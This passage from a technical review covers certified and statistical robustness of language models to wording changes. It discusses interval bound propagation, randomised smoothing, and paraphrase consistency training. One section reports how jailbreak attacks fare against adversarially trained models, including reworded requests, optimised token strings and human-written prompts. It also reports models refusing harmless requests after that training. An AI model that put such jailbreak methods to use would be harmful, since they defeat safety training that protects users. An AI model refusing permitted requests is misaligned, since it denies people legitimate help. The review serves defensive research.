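where L is the ordinary loss, P(inconsistent) is the share of related pairs on which the model's answers conflict, and λ sets how much that share counts. With λ at 0.5, a classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 + 0 = 0.69. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 but contradicts itself on 5% of pairs scores 0.11 + 0.025, or about 0.13. The first term rules out the constant answer, but it does so by using correct labels.

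The framework can also replace the labelled loss with a penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty discourages a collapse, but it can't correct an answer that the original model got wrong. Pres and colleagues add that consistency could make a model too rigid where context should matter, and they do not claim that language models should be perfectly consistent.

The objection therefore rules out consistency as the only goal, which the paper doesn't propose, but there is still a good case for it as an additional goal. Conflicting answers reveal a minimum error rate even without labels. If a model gives conflicting answers to two wordings of a factual question, at least one is wrong, so a model that contradicts itself on 30% of such pairs must be wrong in at least 15% of its answers. However, a model that never contradicts itself could have any error rate from 0% to 100%.

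## What can be proved about the trained model

An attack that rarely succeeds against a model may have missed the model's mistakes. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a small network on film-review sentences with up to three typos. Under the kind of attack used in training, the network classified 74.9% of the test sentences correctly. When the researchers tried every permitted combination of typos, up to 1,436,026 for a single sentence, the network classified all versions correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences.

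A robustness certificate is a proof that a model gives the correct answer on every member of a perturbation set. Testing every member provides such a proof, but most sets are far too large for this. The usual shortcut is to prove that the model is correct everywhere in a simpler region that contains the whole set. This only works if a program can compute such a region from the set's definition, which is easy for an embedding ball or a synonym list. If the proof fails, the model may still be robust, because it may be wrong only in the part of the region outside the set.

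### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a range of possible inputs through a network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and bias b turns them into

μ_new = Wμ + b

r_new = |W| r

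where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The signs don't matter for the radius, because each input can move in whichever direction raises the output.

Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1), no bias and the input (1, 1), where each input number can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. The midpoint of the output range is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and its radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. The output therefore lies between 0.7 and 1.3. It reaches 1.3 when the input is (1.1, 0.9) and 0.7 when the input is (0.9, 1.1).

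Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the range gives the ends of the new range. Here the range stays at 0.7 to 1.3, but a range from −0.2 to 0.4 would become 0 to 0.4.

The last layer gives a range of scores for each label. The method certifies the correct label if the lowest score in that label's range is above the highest possible score of every other label. Suppose the correct label is "positive" and its score lies between 0.7 and 1.3. If the score for "negative" lies between 0.1 and 0.6, "positive" scores higher at every point in the region. If the range for "negative" extended to 0.9, the two ranges would overlap and the result would be inconclusive.

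The whole calculation takes about as much computing as two forward passes, however many texts the region contains.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

IBP bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that they all depend on the same input. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang's overview, a small network has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and its first two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each of these can reach 2. The next neuron adds the first to three times the second, so IBP gives an upper limit of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The true maximum is 6, because the first two neurons can't both reach 2 unless x₂ is 1 and −1 at the same time. A more precise method in the overview, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input, gives an upper limit of 7 but takes more computing.

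These errors compound with each layer. If the absolute weights into every neuron add up to 3, a radius of 0.1 grows to 0.3 after one layer and to about 5,900 after ten. According to *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), IBP typically can't certify anything useful in networks with more than about ten layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT.

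Training can make the bounds much tighter. Gowal and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the worst scores the bounds allow, where the correct label's score is at the bottom of its range and every other label's score is at the top of its own. They start with a radius of zero and increase it slowly. The network then learns weights for which the simple intervals are fairly accurate. IBP may overestimate the inner maximum of the training objective, but unlike an attack, it never underestimates it.

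### Certified word substitution

Jia and colleagues applied this method to synonym lists. For each word in a text, they compute the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and all its substitutes. If the embeddings lie at (0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4), the box runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in the first dimension and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. A single calculation with these boxes covers every combination of substitutes, which for a median film review means 10³¹ versions.

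The table compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model is provably right for every permitted version of the text.

| Training | Film reviews, under attack | Film reviews, certified | Inference, under attack | Inference, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
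| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. For film reviews, it is known to within a percentage point after IBP training, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% after training with random substitutions. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours. However, IBP training made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long and reduced clean accuracy on the reviews from 89% to 81%.

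IBP training helped most when sentences had many versions. With typos, Huang and colleagues' IBP-trained network got every version right for 73.1% of sentences, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training. With synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, the figures were 76.5% and 74.6%.

### Randomised smoothing

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids calculations inside the network, so it also works on BERT. It gives each word a set of related words, replaces every word in the text with a random member of its set, and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this many times and outputs the most common label.

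If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the synonym's set largely overlaps with the original word's set, so the random texts are mostly the same as before. Let q_i be the smallest overlap between the set of word i and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. For a text of N words, no combination of substitutions can change any label's share of the votes by more than

Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_N

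The correct label is certified if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2Q, because an attack could lower the first by Q and raise the second by Q. With three words and overlaps of 1, 0.95 and 0.9, Q is 0.145, so the lead must exceed 29 percentage points, and a prediction of 80% to 20% is certified. With 100 words and an overlap of 0.99 each, Q is 0.63, so the lead would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

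Long texts therefore need complete overlap for nearly every word. Ye and colleagues achieve this by giving the same set to all words linked by a chain of synonyms, provided that the chain contains no more than K words. The method certified 65.6% of film reviews with K at 20 and 81.2% with K at 100, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. With K at 1,000, the random replacements changed the reviews so much that clean accuracy fell to 67.5%.

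With the same kind of small network and the same synonyms, IBP certified 79.7% of the reviews. Smoothing BERT raised the figure to 87.4%. On Amazon product reviews, smoothing certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for IBP.

The certificate applies to the voting system, so a developer has to deploy that whole system and not just the classifier inside it. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the vote shares are estimated from a sample. Sampling can take a lot of computation for language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples per prompt, and certifying 50 prompts in all the paper's configurations took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

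### Why neither method covers free paraphrase

When each word position has its own box, the boxes together contain every mixture of the texts they were built from. For example, to cover the positive phrases "not bad" and "very good", the first box must contain "not" and "very", and the second must contain "bad" and "good". The pair therefore also covers "very bad" and "not good", and a classifier certified to answer "positive" for the whole region would be wrong on both. Paraphrases of different lengths also don't have the same number of boxes. Huang and colleagues exclude paraphrasing and back-translation from what they verify, and Jia and colleagues leave inserted and deleted words to future work.

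Smoothing can handle changes in length. *CERT-ED* (2024) randomly deletes parts of the text and certifies the model's prediction against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. But any limit high enough to cover rewriting "the movie was good" as "an enjoyable thriller", which takes four word edits, also covers the opposite verdict, "the movie was bad", which takes one.

A developer could instead have a language model write the random variants. To prove robustness, the developer would then need to know how much the variants of the original text overlap with the variants of every possible rewording. A synonym table makes this overlap easy to count, but a language model provides no such table. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes choosing a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" as an open problem. *CluCERT* (2025), a recent smoothing method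 for language models, still covers only changes to a few words.

Casadio and colleagues represent each sentence as a single vector, which avoids the problem of differing sentence lengths. They generate variants of a sentence, draw a box around their embeddings, and try to prove that a small classifier gives the same label throughout the box. They could prove this for more boxes when training searched for adversarial examples inside the boxes rather than inside ordinary balls.

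However, the proof covers only the vectors, not the encoder that produces them, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. One of the paper's tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. If the reworded sentence falls inside the box, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it as asking whether the user is talking to a machine.

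### Guarantees about a generator of variants

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used statistical guarantees for language models. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, argue that methods like IBP do not scale to current models and need access to parameters that companies keep private. Their alternative treats the model as a black box:

1. Write a program that generates prompts at random. This defines the distribution that the guarantee is about.
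2. Draw prompts from it independently.
3. Run the model and count the acceptable responses.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the share of acceptable responses over the whole distribution.

The same procedure works if the generator is a language model that paraphrases questions. Suppose the trained model answers 299 randomly drawn paraphrases correctly. If it failed on 1% or more of the generator's paraphrases, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Chaudhary and colleagues use, extends this calculation to samples that include failures. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01% would take nearly 30,000 paraphrases without a failure.

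The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, this version of the model gives an answer this checker accepts on at least 99% of the paraphrases that this generator, with these settings, writes for questions from this source. It does not cover other generators, or users who write differently from this generator. It also doesn't guarantee an accepted answer for any particular wording, and an attacker may be able to find wordings that fail. If the checker accepts wrong answers or the generator changes a question's meaning, the guarantee includes those errors. The test needs new paraphrases, because a model may do unusually well on those it trained on.

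These limits matter less for La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition of semantic robustness, because a random sample can establish the average performance it requires.

Some recent methods estimate more from each sample by making further assumptions. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) tests up to 1,000 word replacements per sentence and, if necessary, transforms the model's confidence scores to fit a normal distribution. The fitted distribution could help estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if it also fits the scores in the tail.

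Other methods combine proofs with sampling. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates definite bounds on a model's behaviour for a single prompt, but its guarantee over a range of prompts is still statistical. A certificate can also establish that a model is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER to show, with 95% confidence, that a small Qwen3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on a set of adversarial prompts.

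*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) comes closest to a formal proof about paraphrases. In its experiment, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 209 questions, and three other language models checked them. For a two-label classifier, the method counts how many of a question's paraphrases get the same label and issues a certificate if the majority is large enough. Its theorem about similarity scores assumes a bound on how far the paraphrases spread in embedding space. The mathematics is formal, but it remains an assumption that the listed paraphrases represent what people would write.

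*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds if new questions are exchangeable with those used to calibrate the method, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. The paper also takes paraphrases into account when scoring answers. In experiments, this made the sets more stable when the wording changed, but the guarantee doesn't cover that stability.

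### Does semantic robustness give "stronger guarantees"?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use "guarantees" informally when they conclude that semantic robustness "provides stronger guarantees for complex linguistic phenomena" on which classically robust models fail. Their evidence is the accuracy measured on sentences with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm, not a formal proof. IBP-trained networks generally did no better on these sentences than ordinary ones.

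For a small set of templates, testing a classifier on every possible sentence can prove exactly which ones it gets right. One template, for example, produces 81 sentences. The test would certify robustness only if the classifier got them all right, and the best of the paper's small networks averaged 64% on negation even after training on negated sentences.

The classical certificates are valid proofs, but the sets they cover may have little practical importance. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained their IBP networks with radii of 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across. Regions that small, like the balls in the tests on BERT-tiny, probably contain no word except the original.

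The experiments therefore support the claim that tests of negation and sarcasm are more relevant to how a model handles language than a proof of robustness within a tiny ball. The paper's abstract is more accurate in saying that semantic robustness "can improve performance" on such phenomena.

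## Measured gains and losses in accuracy

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's evidence for an improvement comes from small networks that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each network had three layers and about 40,000 parameters, and took 25 words as input at a time. They trained 20 networks of each of four types on ordinary sentences, then retrained them with added examples of negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. The added examples came from existing datasets and the test sentences from templates, so the networks could not succeed by memorising the test patterns.

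Before the extra training, all four types classified about 90% of ordinary test sentences correctly, but on the three phenomena they did little better than guessing and sometimes did worse. The table shows average accuracy on the template sentences before and after the extra training.

| Network type | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40.3% → 40.6% | 47.1% → 49.1% | 51.4% → 53.0% |
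| Convolutional | 40.3% → 42.5% | 49.9% → 52.7% | 46.8% → 46.8% |
| LSTM | 47.7% → 63.9% | 51.1% → 63.6% | 55.8% → 48.1% |
| Self-attention | 47.9% → 59.5% | 54.9% → 56.2% | 52.4% → 62.4% |

The training brought a statistically significant gain in four of the twelve cases and a significant loss in one, the LSTMs on sarcasm. The other seven changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

All the significant gains were in LSTMs, which process the words in order and keep a running memory, and self-attention networks, which compare every word with every other. Both can connect "false" with "good" in "It is false that this thriller movie is very good", although the words are seven places apart. The convolutional networks process only three neighbouring words at a time. The fully connected networks have separate weights for each position, so they would have to learn the connection again for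 every pair of positions. These limits probably explain why both types learned almost nothing about negation.

### How much extra data the training needed

The gains depended on how many times the researchers copied the added examples into the training data. With 500 copies, no network improved. With 750, the LSTMs and self-attention networks improved, but with 1,000 or more the benefit disappeared.

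A footnote gives the quantities behind these multipliers. The ordinary training data contained about 112,000 texts, and one copy of the examples for a phenomenon added roughly 500 to 1,000. The added texts therefore outnumbered the original data several times over:

| Copies | Added texts | Ratio to the original data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000–500,000 | 2.2–4.5 | No gain |
| 750 | 375,000–750,000 | 3.3–6.7 | Gains in two network types |
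| 1,000 | 500,000–1,000,000 | 4.5–8.9 | Gains lost |

At the setting that worked, examples of a single phenomenon made up between 77% and 87% of the training data. These were the same few hundred sentences repeated 750 times, which teaches a network much less than an equal number of distinct sentences would. A developer would have to find this narrow range by trial and error, possibly again for each phenomenon. If the researchers chose 750 using the same test sentences, the gains in the first table are somewhat inflated.

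In a separate experiment, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 30 networks on negation and compared them with 30 ordinary ones. Accuracy on unseen negated sentences rose from 49.2% to 54.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.4%. If these changes held in use, the training would raise overall accuracy only where more than about a quarter of incoming texts resembled the negated test sentences, because the loss on other texts would otherwise outweigh the gain.

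### Classically robust networks on the same sentences

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested networks trained with IBP to give the same answer throughout a small box around each embedding. They used two network types and two box sizes, and measured accuracy on the templates and on existing sentences that showed the same phenomena. In the resulting 24 comparisons with ordinary networks, the IBP networks' average accuracy was higher in 10, lower in 13, and the same in one.

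The clearest gain was on negation templates, where the accuracy of convolutional networks rose from 37.5% to 49.5% with the smaller box and to 47.2% with the larger. Guessing would score about 50% if the labels are balanced, so this mostly means that the networks stopped being systematically wrong. On mixed sentiment, the accuracy of the fully connected networks fell from 47.1% to about 29%.

The sarcasm results are hard to interpret. The convolutional networks averaged 64% on the templates with the smaller box, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and 17% with the larger box. Such extreme results suggest that some networks gave nearly every sentence the same label. Both sarcasm templates printed in the paper are negative, and if most of the others are too, a network could raise its score just by answering "negative" more often.

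These experiments support the claim that training a network to be robust within a tiny box does not teach it about negation or sarcasm. They are weaker evidence that semantic robustness training does, because the networks were tiny and even the best stayed below 65% accuracy.

BERT poses a greater challenge to the case for dedicated training. After ordinary training on the same film-review sentences, it classified 79% of the negation templates correctly, 15 percentage points more than the best small networks did even after training on negation. Its clean accuracy was the same as theirs, about 90%. The 79% comes from a single BERT model, because training more was too expensive, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

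BERT is also much deeper than the small networks, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained a very deep LSTM without pretraining as a control. It reached 90% accuracy on ordinary sentences but only 58% on negation. They suspect that BERT's advantage comes mainly from pretraining on a large amount of general text. If they are right, a developer in 2021 could have gained more by switching to a pretrained model than by collecting negated sentences.

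### Paraphrases, embeddings and both together

The small networks show the effect of adding one linguistic phenomenon to training. *MixAT* compares semantic and classical training directly on four large models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but it measures resistance to harmful requests, not accuracy on ordinary questions.

One version of each model was trained to refuse harmful requests that a language model had paraphrased. Another was trained on the original requests with perturbed embeddings. The combined method paraphrases a request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so the search for a perturbation starts from a different point in the embedding space. A simpler variant alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed originals.

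The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. The first three columns of figures give the share of 40 harmful requests that the model answered under an attack that reworded the request, under an attack that added a string of tokens found by a search, and under at least one of seven attacks. Chat quality is a language model's score for open-ended replies. The harmless requests come from XSTest.

| Training | Reworded requests | Optimised strings | Any attack | General knowledge | Chat quality | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
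|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 56.2% | 61.4% | 98.8% | – |
| Earlier text-search method | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Embeddings only | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 54.5% | 53.7% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 56.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Both, alternating | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 54.2% | 47.2% | – |
| Both, combined | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 55.8% | 54.3% | 74.0% | $11 |
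| Combined, plus optimised strings | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 55.9% | 54.6% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on paraphrases alone almost eliminated successful rewordings, and the model still answered 94% of the harmless requests. But optimised strings still got more than half of the harmful requests through, and prompts that people had written to get around safety training got 57.5% through. Embedding-only training stopped all of the human-written prompts and most of the optimised strings, but the model refused half of the harmless requests.

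No method changed general-knowledge scores by more than two percentage points, so that test would have shown almost none of the damage. Even the paraphrase-only version, which kept most of the original model's usefulness, lost seven points of chat quality, and it lost about 15 points on Llama 3 8B and 14 on the two Qwen2.5 models.

Training on paraphrases alone also worked less well on the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. The model still answered 35% of the reworded requests, and at least one attack succeeded on every request. With the combined method, it answered 0% of the reworded requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

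These refusals are less worrying than they seem because XSTest deliberately collects requests that a cautious model might misjudge. After the combined training, Qwen2.5-32B still answered 90% of a separate set of 40 simple, harmless questions phrased much like the harmful ones. After training, a developer can also weaken the add-on by multiplying its weights by a constant below 1. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of usefulness.

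Small differences in the table are unreliable because each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the combined training from three random starting points, the models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of harmless requests. The 18-point gap between combined training with and without optimised strings could therefore be mostly chance. Results also varied when the researchers repeated the attacks on one embedding-only model, with overall success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%.

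The advantage of combining the methods was much larger on a bigger set of 240 requests, where at least one attack succeeded for 6.7% of requests after combined training and 56.2% after embedding-only training. That test left out optimised strings, which would have taken six days of computing per model.

### What the combinations cost

The earlier text-search method in the table, which trains on optimised strings, took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Paraphrase-only training took less than 6 GPU-hours, and the combined method took 8. Writing the paraphrases cost less than a dollar per run. The embedding-only version took about 13 GPU-hours, mainly because it trained for 760 steps while the others trained for 300.

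Adding optimised strings to the combined method made it roughly eight times as expensive, although they made up only a tenth of the training examples. On one type of GPU, the cost rose from about $11 to $80 for Zephyr and from $8 to $64 for Llama 3 8B. The strings reduced the overall attack success rate from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr and from 25% to 15% on Llama.

Preparing all the altered examples once, using the model as it was before training, saves computing, but it weakened the protection. On Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded against 25% of requests, up from 12.5% in the comparable run with fresh examples. On Llama, the rate rose from 25% to 52.5%.

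### Training a model to check its own paraphrase

Choi studied a more ordinary case, in which a model should choose the same correct option when the wording of an exam question changes.

The RoParQ dataset is built from multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each given the question, its options and the correct answer, and each wrote one paraphrase. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original question and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the questions for which Llama got all eight answers right on only one or two of the three wordings. About a third of the 31,610 candidate questions met this condition.

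Training taught small models to restate the question, write a paraphrase of it, check that the same option was correct for both, and then answer. To measure consistency, Choi calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averaged it over all questions, and took the negative base-2 logarithm:

consistency = −log₂( average standard deviation )

An average standard deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and the score rises by 1 each time the deviation halves. The table shows accuracy and consistency before and after training.

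| Model | General accuracy | General consistency | Maths accuracy | Maths consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

All three models became more accurate and more consistent on general knowledge. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent, with its average standard deviation falling from 0.26 to 0.20, but its accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points, or about 57 of the 1,071 test questions. Choi calls this a minor decline and a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness, but it seems more than minor. Mistral answered more mathematics questions correctly but became slightly less consistent.

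The score does not distinguish consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones. A model that gets a question wrong in all three wordings has a standard deviation of zero, the same as one that gets it right in all three. Before training, Mistral answered only a third of the maths questions correctly but scored as more consistent than Llama, which answered nearly three-quarters correctly.

The size of Llama's improvement is uncertain because the dataset's questions were selected using Llama's own inconsistent answers. Almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on these questions. The other two models' answers were not used to select the questions, and their gains were smaller, although Qwen's gain on mathematics was nearly as large as Llama's. This selection may also have favoured faulty paraphrases.

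Unlike the untrained models, the trained models were also prompted to write a paraphrase before answering. Some of the gain may come from this extra step rather than the training. Giving the untrained models the same prompt would have settled this, as would training another copy on the same questions without paraphrases.

Even if the results are taken at face value, training closed only about half of the gap between the smaller and larger Llama models on general knowledge. It reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's average standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter model without this training.

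### How sensitive newer models are to wording

Studies from 2026 differ widely on how much wording still matters, mainly because they measure different things. Romanou and colleagues paraphrased six multiple-choice tests in three ways and recorded the largest drop in average accuracy on each test. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 0.4 percentage points, and five of the six open models tested lost less than one point. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, but its reasoning was set to the minimum.

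Typos and similar damage to individual words lower every model's accuracy far more than paraphrases do, by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. This is roughly the reverse of what one would expect from the argument for semantic robustness, since a typo is a small mechanical change while a paraphrase rewords the text freely. Romanou and colleagues caution that paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy for other models because they tend to use more standard language.

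Faghih and colleagues checked individual questions as well as averages. On school-level maths problems, rewording changed whether Qwen3's answer was correct for 48% of questions in the smallest version (0.6 billion parameters) and 16% in the largest (32 billion). Most of this drop occurred among the smaller versions, and going from 14 to 32 billion parameters reduced the figure by less than one percentage point. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 15%.

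Average accuracy on these problems fell by 3 to 6 points in all 13 models, with no clear benefit from model size. One possible reason is that the original problems are well known and the models had seen them in training.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, looked for difficult wordings on purpose. They trained a small language model to paraphrase factual questions and rewarded it when the meaning stayed the same but another model answered wrongly. They then tested this second model, Qwen2.5-3B, and several others on questions that each had answered correctly in the original wording:

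| Model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |

If GPT-5 had an independent 9.9% chance of failing on each paraphrase, it would have failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 41% of the questions. The actual figure was 26%, which suggests that its failures cluster on particular questions, where its knowledge is probably less secure. All these rates may be too high, because the language model that judged whether the meaning stayed the same also supplied the reward for training the paraphraser. The paraphraser could have learned to make changes in meaning that this judge misses. Yu and colleagues report that training on such paraphrases made answers more robust to rewording in a small trial.

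In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote each test problem about 20 times on average and counted it as solved only if a model answered every version correctly. Microsoft's open model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school maths problems in their original wording but only 38.2% by this standard.

Even a fairly reliable model can show a fall of this size. If it has an independent 5% chance of failing on each of 20 versions of a problem, it will get all of them right only 36% of the time. Invalid rewordings have the same effect. If 2% of them changed the correct answer, about a third of the problems would include at least one. The researchers used a language model to check the rewordings and did not compare its decisions with human judgement.

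Some of the changes also go well beyond paraphrase. They include recasting a problem as program code and breaking it into a series of smaller questions, which made 49% of previously correct answers wrong. The paper's abridged example of such a series includes the questions but none of the measurements needed to answer them. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which may have been correct. Adding blank space made only 12% of correct answers wrong.

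### Whether scale makes the training unnecessary

Data from Thakur and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more stable under rewording in mathematics, and no less stable in general knowledge. On school maths, Phi-4 kept 41% of its correct answers under every rewording, while the weaker Mistral-7B kept 6%. On harder maths problems, Phi-4 kept 26% and Mistral-7B kept none. On general knowledge, both kept about 26%. Thakur and colleagues conclude instead that sensitivity to wording does not fade as models improve, because strong models lose more correct answers than weak ones, but strong models also have more correct answers to lose.

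This agrees with the results for BERT, the Llama models in RoParQ and the Qwen3 family. Larger models and more pretraining reduce errors on reworded questions without training aimed at wording. A developer who only needs good average accuracy on ordinary paraphrases may gain more from a better general model than from dedicated training. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, so the newest models may be more stable than these figures suggest.

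Asking a model to reason before answering helps less consistently. Faghih and colleagues found that it improved both accuracy and consistency in Qwen3, though considerable instability remained. Romanou and colleagues found that typos and similar changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 points without written reasoning and still lowered it by 2.4 points with it.

A model can also paraphrase a question several times before answering it, which requires no training. This raised the share of correct answers for six of the seven models that Faghih and colleagues tested, but often because the models answered questions they would otherwise have declined. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its incorrect answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in incorrect ones, so the method seems more useful for stronger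 models.

Making models larger has not protected them against people who search for a wording that gets a harmful request answered. Before adversarial training, the models in *MixAT*'s experiments complied with 90–100% of the harmful requests under at least one of the attacks tried, and Qwen2.5-32B did no better than Zephyr-7B.

### The results side by side

The table below includes several results from earlier sections. Its rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different models and tests. Results can differ widely even for the same method. *MixAT* reports that 25% of harmful requests succeeded against Llama 3 8B after combined training. Hu and colleagues measured 77%, mostly because they added attacks written by a diffusion model. The results also differ for the model before training, which answered 98% of the harmless XSTest requests in one study and 66% in the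 other.

No study in the table trained the same model by classical and semantic methods with equal compute and then tested it on ordinary users' wordings. *MixAT* comes closest to a direct comparison, but its tests measure resistance to attacks.

| Method and model | Gain | Loss | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-substitution training (A2T), BERT | Success of its own attack on film reviews: 42.9% → 12.7% | None on film reviews; under half a point on inference | Free paraphrases |
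| IBP training, small network | Film reviews with a certificate: 0.1% → 74.2% | Clean accuracy: 89% → 81% | Inserted, deleted or reordered words |
| Training on negation, small networks | Accuracy on negation: 49.2% → 54.9% | Clean accuracy: 90.4% → 88.4% | Effect on other phenomena; pretrained models |
| Embeddings only, Zephyr-7B | Success of optimised strings: 85.0% → 12.5% | Harmless requests answered: 98.8% → 50.0% | Consistency on ordinary questions |
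| Paraphrases only, Zephyr-7B | Success of reworded requests: 87.5% → 2.5% | Chat quality: 61.4% → 54.1% | Consistency on ordinary questions |
| Paraphrases and embeddings combined, Zephyr-7B | Success of any attack: 100% → 15.0% | Harmless requests answered: 98.8% → 74.0% | Consistency on ordinary questions |
| Distributional Adversarial Training, Llama 3 8B | Success of any attack: 100% → 36% | Harmless requests answered: 66% → 46% | Past-tense and translated requests |
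| Skew-aware consistency training, larger guard models | Verdicts changed by a paraphrase: 52.3% → 28.7% | More changed verdicts on restyled harmless replies in one model | Wordings found by a search |
| Paraphrase checking (RoParQ), Llama 3.1 8B on maths | Average standard deviation across wordings: 0.26 → 0.20 | Accuracy: 73.8% → 68.5% | The same training without paraphrases |
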